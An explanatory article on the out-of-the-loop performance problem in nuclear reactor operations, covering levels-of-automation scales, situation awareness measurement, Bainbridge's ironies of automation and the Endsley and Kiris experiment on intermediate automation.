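# The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Levels of Automation in Nuclear Reactor Operations

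## What do reactor operators do, and what does it mean to automate their work?

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the reduced ability of a person supervising automation to notice that it has failed, understand the failure and take over. In a nuclear power plant, that person is usually a licensed operator in the control room, who takes manual control of equipment when the automation running it fails or reaches its limits.

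The out-of-the-loop problem arises in a kind of job that automation created. *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, described a growing class of operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Reactor operators do not yet fit that description well, because they still do a good deal by hand, but designers of new reactors intend to bring them closer to it. In *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*, Boring (2023) expects operators to move from controlling the plant to monitoring it, and one crew, or even one person, to look after several reactors, possibly from another site. Boring calls these predictions speculative and treats only the change from analog to digital equipment as certain.

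Engineers use levels of automation to describe how far a design automates a task. Each level is a step on a scale and represents one way of dividing the task between person and machine. The scales make sense only if you know what the work involves.

### The crew and its four tasks

The most common power reactor is the pressurized water reactor. *Introduction to Pressurized Water Reactor Generating Systems*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, divides such a plant into two cycles. In the primary cycle, water under high pressure carries heat from the reactor core to the steam generators. In the secondary cycle, a separate supply of water boils in the steam generators, drives the turbines as steam, then condenses and returns as feedwater.

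A small crew runs both cycles from one room. In the American plants that Boring describes, a control room supervisor reads the procedure aloud and directs two operators, one at the reactor controls and one responsible for the "balance of plant", roughly the turbine side. Field workers operate equipment elsewhere on the site. The crew uses three-way communication, in which the supervisor gives an instruction, the operator repeats it, and the supervisor confirms that the operator heard it correctly. Operators train for years before they get a license.

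*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) sorts the crew's mental work into four main tasks. Suppose the water level in the primary system begins to fall.

- **Monitoring and detection** means drawing information from the plant to check that it is working correctly. An operator sees the level dropping, or an alarm sounds.
- **Situation assessment** means judging whether conditions are acceptable and, if they are not, finding the cause. The level may be falling because of a leak, because the water is cooling and shrinking, or because the instrument is wrong.
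- **Response planning** means deciding what to do, usually with the help of a procedure.
- **Response implementation** means doing it, for example by starting another pump and closing a valve.

O'Hara and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC add a fifth activity, interface management, which is finding the right screen and arranging the information on it. It contributes nothing directly to the plant, but it takes attention that the other tasks need.

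### Procedures

Written procedures settle much of the response planning in advance. Normal procedures cover expected work such as starting up, changing power and shutting down. Abnormal procedures cover disturbances that the crew may be able to correct while the reactor keeps running, such as the loss of one pump. Crews usually turn to emergency procedures when the reactor has shut down automatically or needs to shut down. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as pressure and temperature, so that a crew could protect the core before working out what was wrong.

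A large share of operators' normal work consists of surveillance tests, which periodically check that safety equipment would work if needed. According to *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024), these tests matter to the operating license because the plant may have to limit its operation if a required check fails. Many of the tests consist of reading values and writing them down, even in newer plants where the control room screens already show them.

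The 2024 paper also notes that operators work by rules while a procedure fits the situation, but have to reason from what they know about the plant when none does, which makes errors more likely. A computerized procedure system, software that presents the steps on screen and may evaluate or carry them out, therefore automates the part of the job that designers had already reduced to rules and leaves the harder part to people.

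### What already runs by itself

Operating plants have long had two kinds of automatic equipment. Control systems hold the plant near its intended condition during ordinary operation. Protection systems act when a measurement crosses a safety limit.

Pressure control is an example of the first kind. The pressurizer is a tank, part water and part steam, connected to the primary cycle. Di Gennaro and Castillo–Toledo (2011) describe its role as keeping primary pressure within a specified range. When pressure rises, valves spray cooler water into the steam, which condenses some of it and lowers the pressure. When pressure falls, electric heaters boil more water. Operators don't have to act while pressure stays within the ordinary range. A set of exam study notes, *Pressurizer Level & Press Control*, lists typical settings: the heaters turn on at 2,250 pounds per square inch and reach full power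 at 2,220, while the spray valves start to open at 2,260 and are fully open at 2,310. If spray is not enough, relief valves open at 2,335 and safety valves at 2,485.

Feedwater control works similarly. The controller described in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* uses the water level in each steam generator and the flows of steam out and feedwater in. It opens or closes a feedwater valve to bring the level back to its target, and a companion system adjusts the speed of the feed pumps.

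The best-known protective action is the reactor trip, or scram, in which control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Many different measurements can trigger one. For example, the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* lists separate trips for high and low pressurizer pressure. Another protective action is safety injection, which pumps emergency cooling water into the primary cycle when measurements point to a serious leak or a similar accident. The signal that starts it also starts many other automatic actions around the plant.

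American rules treat protection separately from control. The NRC's General Design Criterion 20 requires protection systems to sense accident conditions and start the necessary systems automatically. Criterion 24 requires enough separation that an adequate protection system remains if a control component fails. The two systems can share equipment as long as a shared fault cannot disable both. For example, the neutron detectors outside a Westinghouse reactor's core supply signals for both control and protection, according to the neutron-monitoring chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*.

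The division limits the harm an inattentive operator can cause. If a control system drifts and nobody notices, the protection system will normally shut the reactor down, and the plant loses hours or days of production. But a shut-down core still produces heat, and the crew has to diagnose the fault, confirm that the automatic actions took place and bring the plant to a stable condition. The crew can also undo what the automation did. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the plant's condition and cut back the water flow. *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* quotes the judgment that the automatic systems would have saved the plant if the operators had not intervened.

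### What crews still do by hand

Boring describes the control process in American plants as still largely manual, and finds that even the newer digital control rooms have mostly kept the old way of working. Crews start up and shut down the plant, line up pumps and valves, run tests and work through emergency procedures step by step. They also back up the automatic controllers. Suppose a steam generator's water-level instrument fails and reads too high. The feedwater controller responds correctly to the false reading and closes the valve, and the real level falls. An operator has to compare the reading with others, recognize that the instrument is at fault, switch the valve to manual and restore the flow before the reactor trips. This is a fairly ordinary takeover in a present-day plant, and crews practice for it on simulators.

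All the automatic systems described here follow fixed rules. *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities* (Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues) uses "automated" only for such systems, which respond to setpoints or scripts that designers chose beforehand. It defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions by weighing several inputs, states and trends. A fully autonomous system can also adapt to situations its designers did not foresee and compensate for its own failures without outside help. By these definitions, existing plants have automated controls but no autonomous ones. Even a passive safety feature, which cools the reactor by gravity or natural circulation and needs no external power, counts as automated.

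Kim and colleagues, all NRC staff, concede that the field has not agreed on these definitions. The 2024 paper on surveillance procedures calls today's safety systems "autonomous", meaning only that they act without people. The stricter usage is more helpful for the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who knows the setpoints can predict what an automated system will do, at least in principle, and can recognize when it has done something else, but knowing the setpoints is not enough when a system forms its own plans.

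### Ten levels of automation

The scale behind most later ones comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that people steer from a distance. Machines that could do the work entirely alone were out of reach at the time, so they set out the possibilities in between. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, gives the motive as countering a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The scale usually appears in this shortened form:

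| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Presents all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
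| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for supervision. If a computer detects a failing feedwater pump and proposes starting the spare, at level 5 it waits for the operator's approval, which is called operation by consent. At level 6 it starts the spare unless the operator stops it in time, which is called operation by exception. The proposal and the information on the screen may be identical, but if the operator does nothing, the spare stays off under consent and starts under exception. A busy or confused operator can therefore delay a necessary action under consent or allow a wrong one under exception. The NRC's five-level scale for reactors has levels with these two names, although at its exception level the automation seeks approval for critical decisions.

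A reactor trip is closest to level 7, because the system acts first and the alarms follow. Operators cannot veto it. O'Hara and colleagues hold that people should generally be in charge of automation and able to stop it, but they allow exceptions for actions that people cannot perform reliably in the time available or have failed to take.

The scale fits some reactor equipment less well because it was originally limited to single steps. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the title of the 1978 table restricts it to "a single elemental decisive step". Starting a spare pump is such a step, but holding a water level steady for a month or running a power plant is not. The original table also filled three pages and had separate columns for the person and the computer, with arrows showing which action depended on which. For example, the person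 asks for options, the computer finds them, and the person approves one. The short version describes only the computer's side. According to Johnson and colleagues, later researchers stretched the scale to cover whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the scale in the 1978 report was never intended as guidance for design.

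### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages of information processing and gives each stage its own level of automation. A single level for the whole task cannot describe a system that gathers all the data by itself but leaves every decision to a person.

The first stage is information acquisition. A plant automates this stage when a computer collects the readings for a surveillance test, so the operator no longer copies them from a screen. The second stage is information analysis, where a support system might compare readings from across the plant and identify the probable cause of a disturbance. The third is decision and action selection, where a computerized procedure system can check live plant data against the logic of a procedure step and recommend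 what to do. The last is action implementation, which a plant automates when a single command starts a sequence of pump and valve movements.

The stages correspond closely to the four operator tasks, from monitoring to response implementation, so the model can serve as a list of the parts of the crew's work that a machine might take over. It also distinguishes designs that would receive the same overall score. One control room might automate acquisition and analysis heavily and leave decisions and actions to the crew. Another might have operators diagnose every fault and then hand the response to a machine. Both could be called half automated, yet the crews would spend their shifts doing different things and would have practiced different skills by the time something failed. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a Sandia National Laboratories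 study of very small reactors, uses the model for this reason, as a way to choose the level of automation for each stage separately.

The level of automation can also change. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerized procedure that normally runs a series of steps and then stops for the operator. The operator can switch it to a lower level to control each step personally.

### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

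Levels and stages describe the machine's share of the work. To find out what supervision does to the person, researchers need a measure of how well that person understands the plant, and the usual one is situation awareness. The definition comes from Mica Endsley, an American human factors researcher, and Fleming and colleagues set it out along with Endsley's model of three levels:

1. **Perception** of the relevant facts. The operator sees that one steam generator's level reading is high and that its feedwater flow is falling.
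2. **Comprehension** of what the facts mean together. Other instruments show no surplus of water, so the reading is probably false and the controller is responding to it.
3. **Projection** of what will happen next. If the valve keeps closing, the real level will drop until the reactor trips.

These levels of awareness are unrelated to levels of automation. Each level of awareness depends on the one before it. An operator can read every gauge correctly and still not understand what is happening, but can hardly foresee the trip without having noticed the falling flow. Endsley's model also separates awareness from the decisions and actions that follow. A well-informed operator may still choose badly, and a good outcome does not prove good awareness, because a poorly informed operator may be lucky.

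Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Participants work through a scenario on a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments and blanks the displays, and the participants answer questions about the plant from memory. The questions can cover facts (is the level in steam generator B rising, falling or steady?), interpretations (which instrument disagrees with the others?) or forecasts (which limit will the plant reach first if nobody acts?). The simulation then resumes. The simulator records the plant's true state at each freeze, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong and calculate a separate score for each of the three levels.

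SAGAT tests people's awareness instead of asking them to rate it, which is valuable because someone who has missed a fact does not usually realize it. In two studies published in 1995, Endsley tested whether the interruptions disturb the work and whether participants forget what they knew before they can answer, and found neither effect. One difficulty is specific to control rooms, where the displays are always there to consult. An operator who cannot recall a pressure may know exactly where to look for it, but SAGAT counts the answer as wrong. The score also does not measure how quickly the operator would act, so experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem often record how long participants take to recover from a failure as well as how many questions they answer correctly. Higher scores do not always come with faster recovery.

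## How does an operator lose track of a plant that automation is running?

The phrase "in the loop" has two meanings. To an engineer, a control loop is a circuit, such as the one in which a feedwater controller measures a water level, adjusts a valve and measures the level again. In everyday speech, people are in the loop if others keep them informed. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, call this an information loop and object to the phrase "human in the loop" for AI decision systems, which often contain no circuit. A reactor does have control loops, and an operator can be inside or outside them.

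An operator can also be in the control loop but have false information about the plant. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 2006, a software error made the calculated feedwater flow slightly too low, so the control room displays showed less reactor power than the plant was producing. According to the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, the operator then raised power past the licensed limit. The opposite arrangement, in which a controller does the work and the operator follows it closely, can be safe.

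Wilson and colleagues interpret the best-known experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, which Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, as mainly about the information loop. This loop is easy to confuse with the control loop because manual control normally keeps a person in both. Operators who adjust a valve by hand have to look at the level, but they have less reason to look once a controller moves the valve.

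### A leak that the controller hides

In this invented example, a controller keeps the level in a water tank steady. The tank normally needs 60 units of makeup water a minute to replace what the plant draws from it, and the makeup system can supply at most 100. A leak opens, and its rate grows by 1 unit a minute every minute. The tank can lose 200 units before the level is too low.

For 40 minutes the controller keeps opening the valve to match the leak, and the level does not move. Then the makeup flow reaches its maximum of 100. From then on, the shortfall grows by 1 unit a minute every minute, so after *s* more minutes the tank has lost *s*²/2 units. It has lost all 200 units 20 minutes after the flow reaches its maximum.

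| Minute | Leak (units a minute) | Makeup flow (units a minute) | Water lost from the tank (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 200 |

An operator who watches only the level sees no change for 40 minutes and then has 20 minutes to notice the fall, find the cause and act. In practice the time is shorter, because the level falls slowly at first. If the operator notices the fall when a quarter of the margin is gone, 10 minutes are left.

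The level is also a poor guide to the size of the leak. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Thomas, Boring and colleagues, 2013) describes how crews can roughly estimate a leak from how far a tank's level has fallen below its usual value. At minute 50 in this example, the tank is losing 10 units a minute, but the leak is 50 units a minute.

An operator controlling the tank by hand would have had to keep opening the valve further. By minute 20 the makeup flow would be 80, a third above normal. If that made the operator suspicious, 40 minutes would remain, and the extra flow would show the true size of the leak. A busy operator might still miss the leak by making many small adjustments without adding them up. An operator supervising the automatic controller could learn just as much from a clear display of the makeup flow, or from an alarm at 80.

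The controller does help. If the makeup flow had stayed at 60, the tank would have lost its 200 units in 20 minutes instead of 60. But the crew can use the extra 40 minutes only if someone finds out about the leak.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe an incident in which a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power in an engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not realize anything was wrong. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

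Accounts conflict on whether automation masked a leak at the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York. In February 2009, an operator saw water spilling onto the floor of a pump room. It came from a hole in a buried pipe connected to a 600,000-gallon storage tank. A plant spokesman, quoted in Electricity Forum's *Pipe leak at nuclear plant raises concerns*, said the tank's low-level alarm had not sounded because an automatic system was topping up the tank. Entergy's root-cause report for the plant it owned, *CST Underground Recirc Line Leak* (2009), instead describes operators controlling the makeup water themselves, with key valves in manual.

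The operators held the water level in the turbine condenser within a narrow band, so the level there could not reveal the leak. The storage tank's gauge was marked in feet, and Entergy calculated that a leak of 10 gallons a minute would lower the level by about three-eighths of an inch an hour. Most of the plant's ordinary water losses were not metered. People can therefore mask a leak much as a controller can, if nobody can compare the water going in with the water the plant should need. This leak was small, and the NRC concluded in its *Congressional Staff Briefing* (2009) that the tank's level stayed well above the required minimum.

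### What supervision does to attention, understanding and skill

In the invented example, the makeup flow might have been on a screen the whole time. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a trained operator could still miss it, or notice it and fail to recover: declining vigilance, complacency, passive processing, changed feedback, confusion about the automation's mode, poor mental models and loss of manual skill.

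Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention while almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 research for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention to a display that barely changes for more than about half an hour. The leak in the example stays hidden for longer than that. An operator might check the makeup flow carefully at the start of a shift, then less often, and later look at the number without taking it in. According to Bainbridge, requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

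Half an hour is not a fixed limit for a control room crew, whose members talk, move around and respond to alarms. But the crew also has to monitor the alarm system itself. The NRC describes a plant where the system that lights the overhead alarm windows locked up, and the crew did not notice for more than an hour. An operator discovered the fault only because a separate printer recorded an alarm and the matching window did not light.

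Automation cannot fully explain lapses in monitoring, because they also occur without much automation. Thomas and colleagues summarize a 2010 industry report on safety lapses at American nuclear plants, which were largely manual. The causes included crews failing to monitor and cross-check critical indicators and supervisors becoming distracted.

Complacency is too much trust in automation that usually works. A complacent operator may be wide awake, see the makeup flow at 75 and assume that the controller is handling it. The habit is understandable, because checking a reliable controller almost never turns up a fault and there is usually something else to do. The NRC concludes that monitoring suffers most when the automation is reliable and operators have many other tasks. Kaber and Endsley give the example of an airliner that crashed on takeoff at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of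 the people on board. The crew had relied on an automatic system to warn them if the wings were not set correctly for takeoff, and it failed.

Operators can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She also cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

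Passive processing affects even operators who are paying attention. Choosing an action requires an operator to work out what the plant is doing and what will happen next, but an operator who only approves or rejects a computer's choice can skip most of that work. For example, a computerized procedure system might show that a pressure requirement is satisfied, and the operator might confirm the step without noticing whether the pressure is rising or falling. Endsley and Kiris thought this shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the lower situation awareness they found under automation.

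According to Bainbridge, operators controlling a process remember the results of their earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. These results tell them what to expect and what they will need to do. This knowledge takes time to build up, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A passive operator who must take over suddenly has no such period and has to act on very little information. The NRC adds that an unplanned takeover also brings a high workload, because operators have to work out what is happening while doing the tasks the automation was doing.

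Automation also changes the feedback operators receive. Someone moving a valve by hand notices how often it needs adjusting and sees how the plant responds. Once the valve is automated, that information may be on another screen or missing. The NRC finds that displays typically contain too little about an automated system's goals, current activities and performance. A digital display can also freeze at a normal-looking value, which is hard to distinguish from a steady plant. In one chemical plant, an overloaded control system stopped updating its screens during a disturbance. The operators kept moving valves while waiting for a response the screens could not show, and ended up with valves fully open or fully closed. This made the disturbance worse and eventually caused an emergency shutdown.

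Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in. Suppose an operator switches a feedwater valve to manual because of a faulty instrument, and the next shift believes it is back in automatic. The water level drifts, and each person who sees it expects the controller to correct it. Endsley suggests in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that a similar error may have caused the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

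Much of the evidence on mode confusion comes from aviation, but something similar happened at the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio in 2007. Power supplies in the digital feedwater system failed, which led to a reactor trip, and a backup cooling system started and then stopped. The NRC reports that one status light had shown the backup system as operable although it was not in automatic mode, and another had shown a deteriorating power supply as normal. The operators had little chance of discovering either problem from those lights.

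A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, and it shapes how they interpret the readings. An operator who thinks a steady level proves that no water is escaping will misread the tank in the example, however closely they watch it. One who understands the controller will treat rising makeup flow as a sign of a leak and will know that the level can hold only until the valve is fully open. Endsley attributes poor models of automation to complicated systems, unclear displays and training that leaves out rare situations. Operators can also keep a poor model for years, because they have few chances to discover their mistake when the controller works well.

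Loss of manual skill matters once the operator has noticed the problem and taken over. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. The skills most likely to fade are judging how far to move a control and when. An operator who is out of practice might open a feedwater valve too far, close it too far in response, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. The studies Bainbridge cites here compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones and don't follow experienced operators through years of monitoring, so they don't show how fast the skill fades.

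### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, put several of these problems together into an argument about automation in general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they can.
2. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
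3. A takeover usually happens when something is already wrong with the process, so it demands more skill than ordinary control.
4. Operators acquire and keep that skill, and an up-to-date picture of the plant, by controlling it.
5. Automation takes away most of that practice.
6. Operators therefore have to do the hardest part of the job with the least preparation.

Better automation makes the problem worse because failures become rarer, so operators get less practice handling them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The problem may also take a generation to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand and can draw on that experience, while their successors cannot. Reactor crews still do enough manual work that they have yet to face much of this problem.

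Operators can also practice on simulators, as reactor crews do, so the fourth step is open to objection. Bainbridge recommends simulators but points out that they can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Written procedures leave a similar gap, because a plant trains its operators to follow instructions and then relies on them to think for themselves where the instructions fall short.

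Bainbridge also argues that checking a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for an operator. Designers install the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person can, and then ask a person to check them. The operator cannot repeat the calculations in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. "Impossible" seems too strong for much of a reactor. To catch the leak in the example, an operator only needs to know that 80 units a minute is too much. The description fits better where the operator has no simple independent check.

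Neither argument shows that automation makes a plant less safe overall, because a controller may prevent many more failures than it makes harder to handle. Bainbridge also holds that the response has to be automatic when a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurized water reactor. If designers cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the plant.

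*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, criticizes specialists who treat variation in human performance as a defect to control. On this view, common safety measures work only because people adapt them to circumstances. This fits Bainbridge's point about procedures and is a reason not to give monitoring to unskilled staff on the assumption that automation does the difficult work.

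### Why Three Mile Island is an imperfect example

Writers on automation often cite the Three Mile Island accident. Kaber and Endsley list it among the accidents that investigators have attributed to operators' lack of awareness, and the National Research Council used it to show how disastrous an incorrect mental model can be. Both descriptions are fair, but neither shows that it was a clear case of the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

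The accident began when the plant lost its main feedwater. The reactor tripped, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.

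The water level in the pressurizer also misled them. It rose even though the primary cycle was losing water, because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the pressurizer. The control room had no direct measurement of the water level over the core. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, so they cut back the emergency water.

The operators' mental model was seriously wrong because they treated the pressurizer level as a measure of how much water the whole primary cycle contained. That assumption is normally reasonable, but it was false in this case. They were also out of the information loop because the panel did not show that the valve was open.

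But the automatic systems acted visibly, alarms sounded, and the operators were intervening within minutes. No controller had compensated for the fault while the crew's attention drifted. Operators running the plant by hand all night would have seen the same light and the same rising level. The accident therefore cannot show how much of the crew's confusion, if any, came from supervising automation.

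False valve indications have misled other crews too. At Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois, a failed sensor showed a relief valve as closed when it had stuck open. According to the NRC, the operators were surprised when the temperature rose in the torus, the large pool of water that receives the steam.

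## What did Endsley and Kiris find?

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who left decisions to a computer understood the situation less well, and that this poorer understanding was associated with slower decisions after the computer failed. They published the experiment in 1995 as *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Researchers had usually compared a manual task with a fully automatic one. Endsley and Kiris also tested levels of automation in between, to find out whether keeping some control reduces these problems.

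### Five ways to share a decision

The participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. The experiment compared five levels of control:

| Level of control | What the person does | What the expert system does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Decides and acts | Nothing |
| Decision support | Decides and acts | Recommends |
| Consensual AI | Approves | Decides, then acts if the person agrees |
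| Monitored AI | Vetoes if necessary | Decides and acts unless vetoed |
| Full automation | Nothing | Decides and acts |

Consensual AI is operation by consent, and monitored AI is operation by exception. The five levels correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

A separate study by the same researchers shows what such a decision can look like. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, gave people short driving problems on a computer. In one problem, a driver reaches the edge of a town, is running late and can afford only four gallons of gas. A simulated expert system estimates the gas and time for three routes and gives the probability that each is the right choice:

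| Route | Gas (gallons) | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 4.2 | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Middle | 3.2 | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| Slowest | 3.0 | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

The middle route is best because the fastest one needs more gas (4.2) than the driver can buy (4). People who decide for themselves have to compare these two numbers to find this out. If they only approve a recommendation, they can skip the comparison, and under full automation they have no practical reason to make it.

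The 1993 study examined how an expert system should display its confidence. Both groups, 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students, decided fastest when the system labeled its confidence high, medium or low instead of using percentages, bars or ranks. Endsley and Kiris also warned that if a computer resolves uncertainties by itself, the pilot may lose information that matters for a later decision. They tested this concern in 1995.

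### Facts without understanding

In the 1995 experiment, the expert system eventually failed, and Endsley and Kiris measured how long participants then took to decide without it. They also tested participants' situation awareness.

Participants who had worked with the automation still knew the basic facts, but they had a weaker understanding of what those facts meant for the decision. In Endsley's terms, their comprehension was worse but their perception was not. In the driving problem, a participant might remember that the fastest route takes 4.2 gallons without having realized that this rules the route out. If the automation then failed, they would still have to work that out.

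People working with intermediate levels of automation kept some part in the decision. They understood more than people working with full automation and had less trouble when the expert system failed. The experimental case for intermediate levels of automation began with this result.

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) applies the finding to cars, citing it to explain why drivers may misunderstand a situation even while they watch the road. The paper uses definitions from Merat and colleagues (2019), in which a driver is "in" the control loop when steering and monitoring, "on" it when only monitoring, and "out" of it when doing neither. By these definitions, Endsley and Kiris's participants who kept up with the facts while the expert system decided were on the loop. They still lost understanding, so telling a reactor operator to watch the screens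 more carefully would not fix the problem.

### Passive processing or complacency?

Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to passive processing, not to declining vigilance or complacency. The pattern of errors supports this explanation, because people who had stopped paying attention, or who trusted the expert system too much to check anything, should have missed facts as well as their meaning. Skill loss is also an unlikely cause, since the experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to choose a route.

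The argument is weaker against complacency than against inattention. Complacent people can also read every number without thinking about it, so complacency may be what makes them passive. In that case, complacency and passivity are not competing explanations. To test this, an experimenter could keep the level of control fixed and vary how often the expert system makes mistakes. If people understood more when they had reason to distrust the system, complacency would be part of the cause.

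The task may also have made the facts unusually easy to perceive. In a problem like the driving example, all the information is in one short paragraph and a small table, and the participant has nothing else to look at. Pilots work in harder conditions and make different mistakes. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of research on complacency, describes a 1996 analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents. The most common error in situation awareness was failing to monitor, which is an error of perception. Pilots most often failed to monitor because another task had distracted them.

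Complacency also appeared in a 2001 study that Gawron summarizes, in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students who had scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency toward complacency monitored the system less well than the others. So the 1995 finding shows that people can lose understanding while they still have the facts, but it does not show that people usually keep track of the facts when a system is automated, least of all in a control room with hundreds of readings.

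### How far the result reaches

Endsley and Kiris varied the level of control themselves, so their experiment is better evidence of cause than an accident report. Because participants faced the same kind of problem with more or less control over the decision, it is reasonable to conclude that the level of control caused the difference in understanding.

But choosing a route is very different from running a reactor. The route problem doesn't change while the person thinks, whereas a tank keeps draining while an operator looks for the leak. The route also doesn't depend on anything the person did ten minutes earlier, but a plant operator may have to work out which changes came from the fault, which from the controller and which from the crew. The participants were also not trained operators, and they had no procedures or colleagues to help them.

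These differences could make the effect in a reactor larger or smaller. Licensed operators know their plant well and may understand a reading at a glance, even after hours of supervision, but they also have much more to catch up on when they take over.

The experiment also covers only part of the out-of-the-loop problem. Decision time after a failure mainly reflects how well people understand the situation. It cannot show whether people would notice if an expert system kept running but gave bad advice. Gawron describes an experiment from the 1990s in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

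### The case for intermediate levels

Kaber and Endsley presented the argument to chemical engineers at a 1997 meeting in Houston. Like Bainbridge, they criticized designers who automate all they can and leave the rest to the operator. They added that the remaining tasks may have little to do with one another, which makes it hard to train people for them.

According to Kaber and Endsley, this approach pushes operators into three roles that people perform badly. Monitors scan displays for signs that something is wrong. Supervisors do this too, but can choose plans and move tasks between themselves and the computer. Passive information processors follow another controller's actions and accept or reject them.

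Kaber and Endsley proposed that designers instead divide each task by considering what both the person and the computer can do, during failures as well as in normal operation. They expected three benefits:

- Operators would stay involved enough to remain alert and know the state of the process.
- Human judgment would catch some of the computer's bad decisions.
- The process would still gain from the computer's ability to handle data.

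The argument assumes that doing part of a task keeps a person ready to take over all of it. This is plausible if the operator has to work out what the process is doing, but less so if the operator only presses a button to carry out a computer's choice. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on which parts the operator keeps, and Endsley and Kaber developed a new scale to study this.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

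The scale divides a task into four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to see the state of the system. Generating means thinking of options, selecting means choosing one, and implementing means carrying it out. The person, the computer or both can perform each function:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
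| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
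| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Suppose the water level in a tank is falling. Under batch processing, the operator decides to start a spare pump and close a valve, then has the computer do both. Under a rigid system, the computer offers a few responses and the operator has to choose one. Under automated decision making, the operator and the computer can both suggest responses, but the computer chooses.

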